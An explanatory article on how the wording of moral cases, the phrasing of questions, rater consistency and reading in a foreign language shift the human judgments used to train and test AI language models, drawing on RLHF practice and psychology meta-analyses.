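# How wording sways the human moral judgments used to train AI

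## How a human judgment becomes a training label

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train and test them partly on human judgments. People compare two answers to a question and mark the better one, or read a short moral case and record whether an act is wrong. Each recorded judgment is a label, and the person who gives it is a rater, whether a paid annotator, a study participant or an ordinary user. In value learning, researchers hope to infer from these labels what people value, so that a machine can act on it. However, psychologists have found that people's judgments can change with how a situation is worded, even when the facts stay the same, so a label can partly reflect the wording.

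### From a choice to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training with human preference labels, gives two possible answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt answer is that the user will be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm answer is that stress is a normal reaction, with advice to do one quick run-through, pick one or two points for the audience to remember, and then rest. If a rater sees both answers and clicks the warm one, the prompt, the two answers and the click together make up a preference pair.

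Developers collect thousands of such pairs and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer changed to return a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. The language model being trained then answers further prompts, and the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these scores to adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

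OpenAI documented the labelling for InstructGPT, an older system, unusually well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and built the reward model's training set from some 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers, and the researchers broke every ranking into pairs, so four answers yielded six pairs and nine yielded 36. To save money, they had only one rater label most comparisons. Raters agreed about 73% of the time, and carelessness does not explain all of the remaining disagreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts preference labels with the answers in a mathematical dataset, describing the labels as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and on which two reasonable raters may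 differ.

Turning a judgment into a label discards some information. According to Lambert, raters in one early Anthropic project marked on an eight-step scale how strongly they preferred one answer over another, and the developers then reduced each mark to an either/or choice for the reward model. A slight preference for a pleasant tone would then count as much as a strong objection to a falsehood.

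RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models to imitate example answers, and they reward correct solutions in domains such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. According to Lambert, preference training is used where programs cannot check the result, for style and for human preferences that are hard to quantify. Some methods train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. AI systems also supply some of the labels, though outsiders do not know what share they supply for the latest models.

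### The Bradley–Terry rule

To get from choices to numbers, most developers use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the warm answer has a reward of 1.5 and the blunt one has 0.5, the difference is 1, and the probability that a rater picks the warm answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. With equal rewards it would be 50%, and with a difference of 3 it would be 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards does not change the probability. The warm answer's reward minus the blunt one's is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the warm answer.

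Training applies the rule in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and searching for scores that make them probable. For each pair, the reward model's penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater clicks the warm answer and 1.31 if the rater clicks the blunt one, in which case training pulls the two scores towards each other. Over many pairs, the scores settle where they best match the raters' choices.

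*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) spells out the formula's assumptions about the rater. Each answer has a utility for the rater, who perceives it with some random error and picks whichever answer looks better at the time. The relative odds of choosing either of two answers do not depend on which other answers are available. The reward difference can be multiplied by a coefficient β, which describes how precise the rater is. At zero the rater chooses at random, and at very high values the rater always picks the better answer. The common version sets β to 1 for everybody and fits one set of rewards to all raters, as if they had the same preferences.

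Real raters break these assumptions in several ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, describes cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison. It also cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot show how preferences differ across a group of raters.

An easily overlooked assumption is especially important for the study of wording. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) calls it method independence, meaning that the preferences recovered should be the same whatever the framing and context of the question. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting instead that people often construct a preference while they are answering. In Wu's own experiment, fifty people compared pairs of AI answers. On 200 trials, the software then showed participants the answer they had rejected, labeled as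 their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object in 91% of these trials. Their original choices were not necessarily arbitrary, since they no longer had both answers in front of them and had little reason to suspect a trick, but the result fits poorly with the idea that raters consult a fixed inner ranking.

Raters' random errors, such as misreading an answer or slipping up when tired, tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. But if most raters make the same mistake, such as taking a confident tone for accuracy, averaging more labels doesn't remove it. The Bradley–Terry rule has no separate term for this shared bias, so it becomes part of the reward.

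### Verdicts on moral cases

Preference pairs mostly touch on morality in passing. In the InstructGPT project, raters marked only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts as requests for a moral judgment. Researchers who want many moral judgments ask for them directly. A person reads about an act and records whether it is acceptable, or how wrong it is. Developers can use these verdicts to train a model to predict them, or to test a model by counting how often its verdicts match the human ones.

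Many of the experiments on wording use the same two cases. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless it is diverted onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which stops it but kills him. Psychologists call the footbridge case personal because the harm involves direct physical contact, and the switch case impersonal because the harm happens at a distance. According to *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua that also reviews earlier surveys, about four-fifths of participants typically approve of diverting the trolley and only about half approve of pushing the man. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three such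 dilemmas in ten languages. They found the same qualitative pattern in every country, though its strength varied considerably.

Researchers usually code a "yes" in either dilemma as utilitarian and a "no" as deontological. Utilitarianism judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, so five lives outweigh one. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, such as a rule against killing, which can forbid an act even when it would lead to a better outcome. These codes describe only the answer. Someone may say "yes" without weighing welfare at all, and a trolley case doesn't test whether they show distant strangers the same concern as friends, which utilitarianism also requires.

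### Telling wording from substance

The drop from four-fifths to a half is not an effect of wording, because pushing a man and throwing a switch are different acts. Isolating the effect of wording requires a substitution test, in which researchers reword a text while keeping its facts, options and reasons the same, show each version to a comparable group of raters, and see whether their judgments differ. A surface feature is any property of wording or presentation that researchers can change within these limits. The substance is the rest, meaning the facts of a case or the claims and reasons in an answer.

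The effect of a typeface on moral judgments is easy to identify because changing the typeface doesn't change the events being judged. If fewer people approve of pushing the man in front of the trolley when the footbridge dilemma is printed in a hard-to-read typeface, the typeface caused the difference.

Politeness is harder to classify. An experimenter can remove the courtesies from an answer without changing its claims, so politeness counts as a surface feature under the test. But rudeness can wrong the person who receives it, so a rater who marks down a contemptuous answer may be responding to something morally important. The rater may also be following instructions. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to look for harmless answers, and gave treating people with kindness and respect as an example. They listed clear language under helpfulness. The test can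 therefore show that wording changed a judgment, but not that the judgment was mistaken.

Lambert's two answers to the panicking user differ in content as well as tone, because only the warm one includes a tip to settle on one or two main points. A rater who prefers it may like the sympathy or the tip. To test the effect of warmth alone, an experimenter would have to add the tip to the blunt answer or cut it from the warm one.

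Wording can enter a label in four places:

- **The case.** A writer can describe the same outcome as four hundred deaths or as two hundred survivors out of six hundred.
- **The question.** Participants in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* judged whether it was "morally right" to hit the switch, while those in *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* judged whether it was "morally acceptable". In *Latent Fairness in Adults’ Relationship-Based Moral Judgments* they rated, from 1 to 6, whether they should do it. An act can be acceptable without being something one should do, so these questions may differ in substance as well as in words.
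- **The answer being judged.** Its tone, length and air of confidence can vary while its claims stay put. Verdicts on bare cases do not have this entry point, since there is no answer to judge.
- **The language the rater works in.** Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English. Of the 19 raters who filled in a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The survey results give nationality and not first language, but it is likely that a good many of these raters were judging in a language they had learned second.

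### How large is an effect?

Some experiments on wording report a percentage of "yes" answers and others an average on a rating scale, so researchers compare them using a standardised effect size. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If raters who read one wording average 4.00 on a six-point scale, those who read another average 3.64, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d is 0.36/1.2, or 0.3. Hedges' g corrects d for small samples by multiplying it by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. The correction lowers the figure by 2% with 40 participants and by almost nothing with several hundred. By a common convention, which Wu also follows, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

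A d of 0.3 means little to most readers until it becomes a percentage. The usual conversion goes through odds, the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no":

ln(odds ratio) = d × π/√3 ≈ d × 1.81.

Suppose 30% of raters approve of an act under one wording, and a second wording raises approval by d = 0.3. The logarithm of the odds ratio is 0.54, so the odds ratio is about 1.72. The starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplied by 1.72 they become 0.74, which corresponds to a "yes" rate of about 42%. The same d moves the rate by fewer points when most people already agree:

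| Starting "yes" rate | d = 0.2 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 42% | 51% |
| 50% | 59% | 63% | 71% |
| 80% | 85% | 87% | 91% |

A Bradley–Terry reward difference is also a logarithm of odds, so these figures can also be read as differences in reward. A stylistic change that shifts raters' choices by d = 0.3 has the same effect as 0.54 points of reward, enough to turn an even split between two equally good answers into 63 to 37.

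Converting d into a percentage of "yes" answers assumes that each rater has some inclination to approve and says "yes" when it passes a fixed threshold. It also assumes that these inclinations follow a logistic distribution across raters, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, and that new wording shifts the whole curve without changing its width. Moral judgments may not fit these assumptions. If a third of raters would refuse to push the man under any wording, the wording can affect only the rest, and a percentage computed from d will be inaccurate. The formula also applies only to a d that compares separate groups. Some studies, including Wu's, report a paired version, d_z, which divides the average difference by the spread of the differences within matched pairs and can be much larger or smaller than d for the same shift in judgment.

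## Framing the case and wording the question

Anyone who writes a moral case for raters has to decide how to describe the outcomes and how to phrase the question. Psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments on outcome descriptions, but far fewer on question phrasing.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known of these experiments is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that is likely to kill 600 people, and choose between two programmes to fight it. One group reads how many people each programme would save, and another reads how many would die.

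| Programme | What participants read | People who survive | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 200 | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 600 or 0 | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 200 | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 600 or 0 | 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 dead, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are also the same, because a one-third chance that nobody dies is a one-third chance that everybody is saved. The gamble saves 200 people on average, as many as the sure option. Someone who judges the programmes by their outcomes should therefore make the same choice in both versions. Instead, most participants avoided the risk when they read about survivors and accepted it when they read about deaths. Psychologists call this a valence framing effect, because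 one description is positive and the other negative.

Participants in the disease problem say which programme they would favour. The question does not mention right or wrong, so answering it is more like choosing between two chatbot answers than judging an act. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) still count the answer as a moral judgment in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. That is generous, because their own criteria exclude studies that ask only for a preference, but other people's lives do depend on the choice.

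A framing effect can be large without changing the majority's answer. In *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money*, participants gambled with lives 42% of the time when the options were described as losses and 18% of the time when they were described as gains. With money, the rates were 65% and 27%. A developer who kept only the most common answer about lives would have recorded the sure option under both wordings and missed the shift of 24 percentage points. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the same developer would have recorded opposite labels for the same choice.

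### The average effect and the spread around it

McDonald and colleagues gathered 109 articles with 146 experiments and almost 50,000 participants. Each experiment described a moral case in both positive and negative terms while keeping the expected outcome the same. In the experiments that compared separate groups of people, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57).

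A d of 0.50 adds 0.91 to the logarithm of the odds, using the conversion in the previous section. If the percentages choosing an option under the two wordings are equally far above and below 50%, about 61% of people choose it under one wording and 39% under the other. Tversky and Kahneman's percentages correspond to a d of about 1.2, so the effect in the most famous example is more than twice as large as the average effect.

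Even the average is probably too high. Journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a weak one, and this matters most for small studies, whose results vary more by chance. McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with weak effects, and a suspicious cluster of results right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. They then used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the weak side and adds hypothetical ones until the results are symmetrical. This added 93 results to the original 243 and lowered the average to 0.22. In percentages, the gap shrinks from 61 against 39 to about 55 against 45.

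Trim-and-fill attributes the whole imbalance to missing studies. But small experiments can also produce stronger effects for other reasons, such as researchers choosing cases where they expected a large shift, so 0.22 may be too low. McDonald and colleagues settle on a range of roughly a quarter to half of a standard deviation.

According to the meta-analysis, about 80% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and the standard deviation of the underlying effects is about 0.32. If those effects are normally distributed around 0.50, 95% of them lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. In some settings, then, framing would have no effect or a slight effect in the opposite direction, while in others its effect would be nearly as strong as in the original disease problem. A developer therefore could not correct a particular set of labels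 by subtracting the pooled effect.

Some of this variation depends on the case. The unaltered disease problem gave an average d of 0.55, against 0.46 for everything else. Changing the number of lives or replacing the disease with another catastrophe made almost no difference. However, 207 of the 243 results came from the disease problem or such a variant. If every result counted equally, the averages would imply a d of only about 0.3 for the other 36, before any correction for missing studies. The only 25 results from cases with no human life at stake averaged 0.43, not significantly different from the 0.51 for matters of life and death. There is therefore little evidence about lying, unfairness and disloyalty, which a chatbot's users are more likely to ask about than a choice between two epidemic programmes.

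In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) described the options in trolley cases as either killing or saving. The choice of verb strongly influenced the answers, with more participants agreeing to act when they read about saving. In their second study, the order of the dilemmas changed the pattern of answers for one set of problems but had no major effect for two others. They concluded that such effects were not always large and did not always appear.

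### How many people change their minds

The gap between two groups that read different wordings measures the net shift in answers, not the share of people whose minds the wording changed. In the disease problem, the share choosing the sure option drops from 72% to 22%. This doesn't establish that the wording swayed exactly half the participants, because no one saw both versions and any switches in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

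If the same people had answered both versions, the results would fit anywhere from 50% to 94% of them changing their answer. The figure would be 50% if everyone who changed moved from the sure option to the gamble, and 94% if 72% moved that way and 22% moved from the gamble to the sure option. With the corrected average effect, where 55% choose an option under one wording and 45% under the other, the range is 10% to 100%.

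An earlier review concluded from group differences of this kind that framing leaves about 80% of people's moral intuitions unchanged. McDonald and colleagues reject that inference. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between separate groups cannot accurately estimate how much framing affects moral judgments, so they showed the different versions to the same participants, for four types of moral framing. They concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable, but not that moral judgments in general are.

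Asking people twice creates another problem, because they often change their answers even when the wording stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas, including the footbridge case, in which an action would cause one death but save several other people. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in the story should take that action. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

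About half of the ratings shifted, by nearly two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". That share ranged from 8% for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for a switch that would redirect poisonous gas. Few of the changes seem to have come from further thought. Only 16% of those who returned for a third round said they had changed their mind about a scenario after thinking about it or discussing it, and people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports similar instability in decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks and changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time.

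These figures are a baseline for any experiment that shows both framings to the same person. If 20% of participants reverse their answer when the wording changes, a good part of that may be ordinary inconsistency. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), for example, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, and they rated the two cases in a pair differently 62% of the time. But the average difference was only about one point per pair, which is close to the average change that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found with the same wording a week apart. The comparison is rough, since people should be more consistent within one session than across a week. Separating the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency would require a control group that reads the same version twice.

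Participants in *Fallible but improvable* then had a chance to reconsider. Those who saw the cases separately again reduced their inconsistency by 23% on average, while those who saw both members of a pair on one screen reduced it by 38%. When the researchers also showed people their earlier answers and asked whether these were consistent, the reduction was 48%, but the difference from 38% was not statistically significant. Many people evidently regarded the cases as equivalent once they could compare them, and did not want to defend judging them differently, but 30% of the inconsistent pairs did not change. People may also be poor at finding such inconsistencies on their own. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, found in two representative British samples that people noticed inconsistency in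 other people's judgments more often than in their own.

For a training set, random wavering by raters matters less than a wording that pushes most of them towards the gamble, such as a description in terms of deaths, because only the wording creates a shared bias. Comparing separate groups is the right way to measure that bias, though it cannot show which raters were affected.

### Different words for wrong

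The wording of the question can also shift answers. Survey researchers have long known that people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden, although the two answers amount to the same policy. If a developer asked half the raters whether a chatbot should be allowed to give some piece of advice, and the other half whether it should be forbidden to give it, the two groups' labels could differ for this reason alone.

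In 2010, researchers looked for similar differences among the words that psychologists use for moral disapproval. They gave 740 American adults 15 short stories and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong". Each participant saw one of four adjectives throughout, either alone or after "morally": "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The stories included three trolley cases, taboo acts without a victim, theft, deceit, drunk driving and messy eating.

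The differences were small. Average agreement was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered average agreement from 5.76 to 5.57. The adjective accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings. The order of the stories mattered much more in the trolley cases, where average disapproval was 3.73 when participants read the switch case first and 4.90 when they read it last.

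Wording had no detectable effect on judgments of the stories about theft, deceit and drunk driving. It had more influence on judgments of taboo and disgusting acts, for which few people could rely on a clear rule or law. The researchers concluded that the choice of word did not undermine psychological studies of moral judgment. Because average ratings stayed on the same side of the scale's midpoint, they argued that wording changed how strongly people condemned these acts, but not whether they condemned them.

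Messy eating in public seems to be an exception in the team's own data. Agreement averaged 5.52 without "morally" and 4.44 with it, on either side of the midpoint of 5. A developer who turned those averages into yes-or-no labels would record that the behaviour is wrong but not morally wrong. The participants may have meant exactly that, since people can think eating messily in a restaurant is bad manners without thinking it immoral. If so, "morally" changed the substance of the question, and the participants answered both versions sensibly.

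A 2017 experiment with 660 participants had less reassuring results. Its dilemmas all involved committing a smaller wrong to prevent a greater harm. Each participant judged one dilemma in six ways: whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the person should do it, and whether it was the best action. Participants also read three versions of the dilemma, in which the act was legal, carried a four-year prison sentence, or had no stated legal status.

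People judged the act more harshly when asked whether someone should do it, or whether it was the best action, than when asked using any of the other four terms. They also judged it more harshly when it was illegal (an average of 4.37 out of 7) than when it was legal (3.35). Legality affected judgments of impermissibility almost twice as much as the other judgments, which makes sense because people also use "permissible" for what the law permits. This last result is less certain, since it did not appear when the researchers analysed the data by dilemma instead of by participant.

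The researchers suggested that "should" and "best" draw attention to the calculation of costs and benefits, and that people condemn the act more strongly to avoid seeming cold. A simpler explanation is that an act can be acceptable without being what the person should do or the best option available. However, an earlier trolley experiment, which the 2017 paper cites, found that more people said the trolley should be diverted than said diverting it was permissible. That result is much harder to defend as a careful distinction between the two words, because an act that someone should do must at least be permissible.

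The two teams drew different conclusions partly because they set different standards. The 2010 team asked whether psychologists who use different words are still studying the same thing, and for that purpose a difference of a third of a point on a nine-point scale was negligible. The 2017 team objected that a small effect is not the same as no effect, because they were asking whether the words are synonyms, and any reliable difference is evidence that they aren't.

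Their designs also favored opposite results. A participant who sees only "blameworthy" has nothing to compare it with and may read it as a general request for disapproval. Someone who answers six similar questions in a row has reason to look for differences between them, and may exaggerate those differences because the researcher seems to expect different answers. Finally, the largest differences in 2017 involved "should" and "best action", which the 2010 team had not tested but had recommended for later work.

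The 2010 design is the better guide for most labelling, because a rater normally sees one form of the question. Its results suggest that replacing "wrong" with "inappropriate" would do little harm in clear cases, though even a third of a point can decide a yes-or-no label when opinion is almost evenly divided. The 2017 results are more relevant to a developer who combines datasets. If raters judge whether an act is acceptable in one dataset and whether a person should do it in another, their answers may be compatible, but a model trained on both will treat them as disagreement.

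Whether people judge acts separately or together can matter as much as how the question is worded. In six studies with 719 participants, *Moral preference reversals* found that when participants saw two acts separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When they saw the acts together, the ranking reversed. A plausible reason is that the number of lives saved is easier to appreciate beside another number. A model trained on separate ratings could therefore learn the opposite ranking from one trained on preference pairs.

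### From experiments to labels

Critics of this research often object that the cases are hypothetical. Few people will ever choose between two epidemic programmes, and participants who read about such a choice on a website may give it less attention than they would give a real one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that this makes it hard to draw conclusions about moral judgment in ordinary life. The objection is weaker for training labels, because raters who judge short moral cases are also reading about invented people on a screen, often for modest pay. But it is serious when a developer treats their answers as evidence of what people would want a machine to do in a real emergency.

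Most participants in these experiments were also lay people without training in ethics. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference in framing effects between students and others, or between online and laboratory experiments, so the results probably extend to the online workers who supply many labels. Hiring moral philosophers might not help much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that philosophers' judgments of trolley cases also depended on the order in which they read them. The order even affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which is supposed to explain why diverting the trolley is different from pushing the man. Professional raters differ from both groups because they may judge hundreds of cases under written guidelines, and these experiments didn't include that kind of practice or guidance.

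Framing experiments change one feature at a time, but real collections of cases vary in many ways at once. McDonald and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether different framing effects add up, multiply or interfere with one another. If many people write the cases independently, some will describe deaths and others survivors, and part of the effect may average out. But in a dataset built from a single template where, for example, every case describes the deaths and every question asks what someone "should" do, the same wording influences all the labels, and the data contain no other wording that would reveal its effect.

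## Judging in a foreign language

A careful translation of a moral case changes its words but keeps its facts, options and reasons, so the language a rater reads in is a surface feature. To measure its influence, psychologists give people the same dilemma either in their native language or in one they learned later. In many of these experiments, people reading in the foreign language were more willing to accept harm for a greater good. Psychologists call this the moral foreign-language effect.

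### The footbridge dilemma in two languages

The founding experiments appear in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014). The researchers gave the footbridge dilemma to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel, and randomly assigned each person to a native or a foreign language. The share who chose to push the man was 20% in a native language and 33% in a foreign one. The gap varied widely between countries. None of the Koreans chose to push him in Korean, and 7.5% did in English. Among the 18 people in Israel, 10% did in their native language and 75% did in Hebrew. Without the group in Israel, the overall rates were 21% and 31%.

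The second experiment had 725 participants, all native speakers of Spanish or English who had learned the other language. The share who would push the man rose from 18% in the native language to 44% in the foreign one. Approval of diverting the trolley in the switch dilemma hardly changed, from 81% to 80%. Both groups were more willing to push in their foreign language, so the cause cannot be something peculiar to either language or its culture.

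The switch dilemma also helps to rule out guessing. People who don't understand a question may answer at random, which would move an approval rate of 18% towards 50%. But guessing could only have raised it to 44% if about four in five foreign-language readers had guessed, which would also have lowered approval in the switch dilemma from 81% to about 56%. One weakness is that everyone in the same classroom read the dilemmas in the same language. Classmates may think alike, so these 725 people provide less independent evidence than 725 people each assigned a language individually.

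Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, repeated the comparison with Italian, Chinese and German speakers. Among the Italians, 13% approved of pushing the man when the dilemma was in Italian and 40% when it was in English or German. Among the Chinese participants, 10% approved in Chinese and 22% in English. Across all three studies, the average effect was d = 0.52 for the footbridge case (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.71) and d = 0.11 for the switch case (−0.07 to 0.29). The interval for the switch case includes zero, so those results are compatible with either no effect or a small one.

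The German speakers judged two further cases. In one, a person who is short of money finds a rich person's wallet and considers keeping the cash. Participants found this more permissible in English (an average of 2.42 out of 7) than in German (1.90). In the other, a parent can smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing everyone in a cellar. The difference between languages was not statistically significant in this case. Geipel and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the baby would die either way.

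The wallet result doesn't fit the usual description of the effect. The researchers coded keeping the money as the consequentialist answer, but it benefits only the finder, so it isn't a sacrifice for the greater good. If a foreign language makes people more tolerant of keeping the money, it may be making them less strict rather than more utilitarian. But with only 72 participants, the study could not show that language affected the four moral cases differently.

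### Four meta-analyses

Four meta-analyses from 2021 and 2022 all found an effect, but they disagree about when it occurs. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found it in both moral dilemmas and risky choices. In the moral studies, its size depended on how similar the two languages were, but not on how well participants knew the foreign language. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas and found that more proficient speakers were less likely to give the utilitarian answer.

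A third team pooled 91 experiments with 13,886 participants. About four-fifths of the experiments used moral dilemmas, and the rest used risky choices. Using a foreign language multiplied the odds of the utilitarian or unbiased answer by 1.34, enough to turn an even split into 57 to 43. But results varied so much that the team expected the odds ratio in a similar new study to lie between 0.29 and 6.11. Starting from an even split, those extremes would put the share of utilitarian or unbiased answers at 22% and 86%. None of the characteristics the team tested, including proficiency and whether a dilemma was personal or impersonal, explained the variation.

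*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest breakdown by type of case. It combines 46 samples totaling 9,672 people and reports an overall effect of g = 0.23.

| Type of case | Number of results | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dilemmas | 50 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| Impersonal dilemmas | 33 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
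| Everyday moral cases | 13 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

For personal dilemmas, a g of 0.32 would turn an even split into 64 to 36. This g is well below the 0.59 that Zhu and colleagues give for Costa's second experiment. Their average may be slightly too high, because they entered that experiment twice, once for all 725 participants and again for the Spanish and English speakers separately.

The abstract reports no effect for impersonal dilemmas, but the interval in the paper's results excludes zero. The effect seems to depend on how participants answered. It was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, when they answered yes or no, and 0.27 when they used a rating scale. A scale can record a change of opinion that is too small to turn a "no" into a "yes". But there were only eight rating-scale results, four of them from one study, so that study's choice of dilemmas could also explain the difference.

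Everyday cases matter most for training labels, because raters rarely judge anything like the footbridge dilemma. A chatbot's users are more likely to ask whether they should tell a friend an awkward truth. The evidence for a language effect is weakest in these everyday cases. Four of the 13 results are above 0.5, all from experiments by Geipel's team with between 48 and 78 participants. The two largest experiments, with 708 and 667 participants, found effects of 0.04 and 0.01. Larger studies are usually the better guide when results differ in this way. The pooled interval is less conclusive. If judgments were evenly split to begin with, it would be consistent with anything from a drop of one or two percentage points to a rise of about twelve.

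### Speakers who know the language well

Professional raters presumably read their working language better than many of the students in these experiments did. In *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024) sorted 57 experiments by how highly participants rated their own command of the foreign language. With personal dilemmas, about 85% of the experiments on intermediate speakers found a statistically significant effect, compared with about half of those on highly proficient speakers. Counting significant results is crude, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Still, experiments with the footbridge dilemma itself found no significant effect among Hindi speakers whose English was close to native or among Swedish speakers very proficient in English.

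Two other studies also found either no effect or an inconsistent one. *Wait, Did I Do That?*, a thesis, tested 119 German speakers and 68 Dutch speakers with excellent English, and found no influence of language on their initial moral choices in either of its two experiments. *Foreign to whom?* tested 196 Italian–English bilinguals. Their history with the foreign language affected their answers in only some dilemmas, and did not always produce the usual effect.

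The meta-analyses may disagree about proficiency because most experiments measure it poorly. Participants usually rate themselves, and the meta-analyst often has only each sample's average rating, which hides the differences between individuals. Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues (2024), in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, used both a language test and self-ratings. Proficiency changed the size of the language effect when measured by the test, but not when measured by self-ratings. The experiment itself seemed to affect the self-ratings, since Italians who had just read the dilemmas in English rated their English higher than those who had read them in Italian.

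The most recent experiments, reported in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026), found no effect on moral choices. The participants were Americans who spoke fluent Spanish, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The paper is a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data, which makes a null result more likely to be published. In the first study, 150 people judged 24 dilemmas. The odds of a utilitarian answer in Spanish were 0.98 times those in English (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.38), and this ratio did not differ significantly between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

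Spanish did change how participants reached their answers. They took longer, felt less sure of their first response and, when they could reconsider, had about twice the odds of reversing it. The second study used different dilemmas and had 121 participants. They again took longer in Spanish (32 seconds per decision, compared with 20 in English), but were not significantly less confident or more likely to reverse their decisions.

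Hu and colleagues conclude that the moral foreign-language effect may not be robust and that journals may have favoured positive results. But their design may have hidden some of the effect. Participants had to pass a reading test in their assigned language before starting, and the first study ended with 91 people in the English group but only 59 in the Spanish group. The test may have excluded weaker Spanish readers, the people in whom earlier studies found the largest effects. This screening makes the result more relevant to labelling, because a developer would also want to screen raters for reading ability.

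### Why a foreign language might change a judgment

Costa and colleagues proposed that using a foreign language weakens emotional reactions. People react less strongly to emotional phrases in a language they learned at school, so the thought of pushing a man to his death may disturb them less, and they may give more weight to the number of lives saved. This would explain why the effect is larger in the footbridge dilemma than in the switch dilemma.

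Geipel and colleagues tested the idea by asking their Chinese participants how upset, worried and sad each dilemma made them. Participants reported less distress in English, as the theory predicts. But distress fell by about the same amount in both dilemmas, while only the footbridge judgments changed. Differences in distress did not account for the change in judgment either. Participants rated their feelings after answering, so the ratings may not capture what they felt while deciding. But regional languages pose a further problem for the theory. People typically learn Venetian, a language of north-eastern Italy, in infancy and use it with family and friends. According to Peressotti and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that Venetian stirred emotions as strongly as Italian, yet more people chose to push the man when they heard the footbridge dilemma in Venetian.

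A rival explanation is that people find it harder to recall moral rules in a foreign language. Geipel's team proposed this because it fits both the wallet dilemma, where the rule against stealing is obvious, and the footbridge dilemma, where a rule forbids pushing people. No comparable rule forbids throwing a switch. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* similarly concludes that language affects which reasons and norms come readily to mind.

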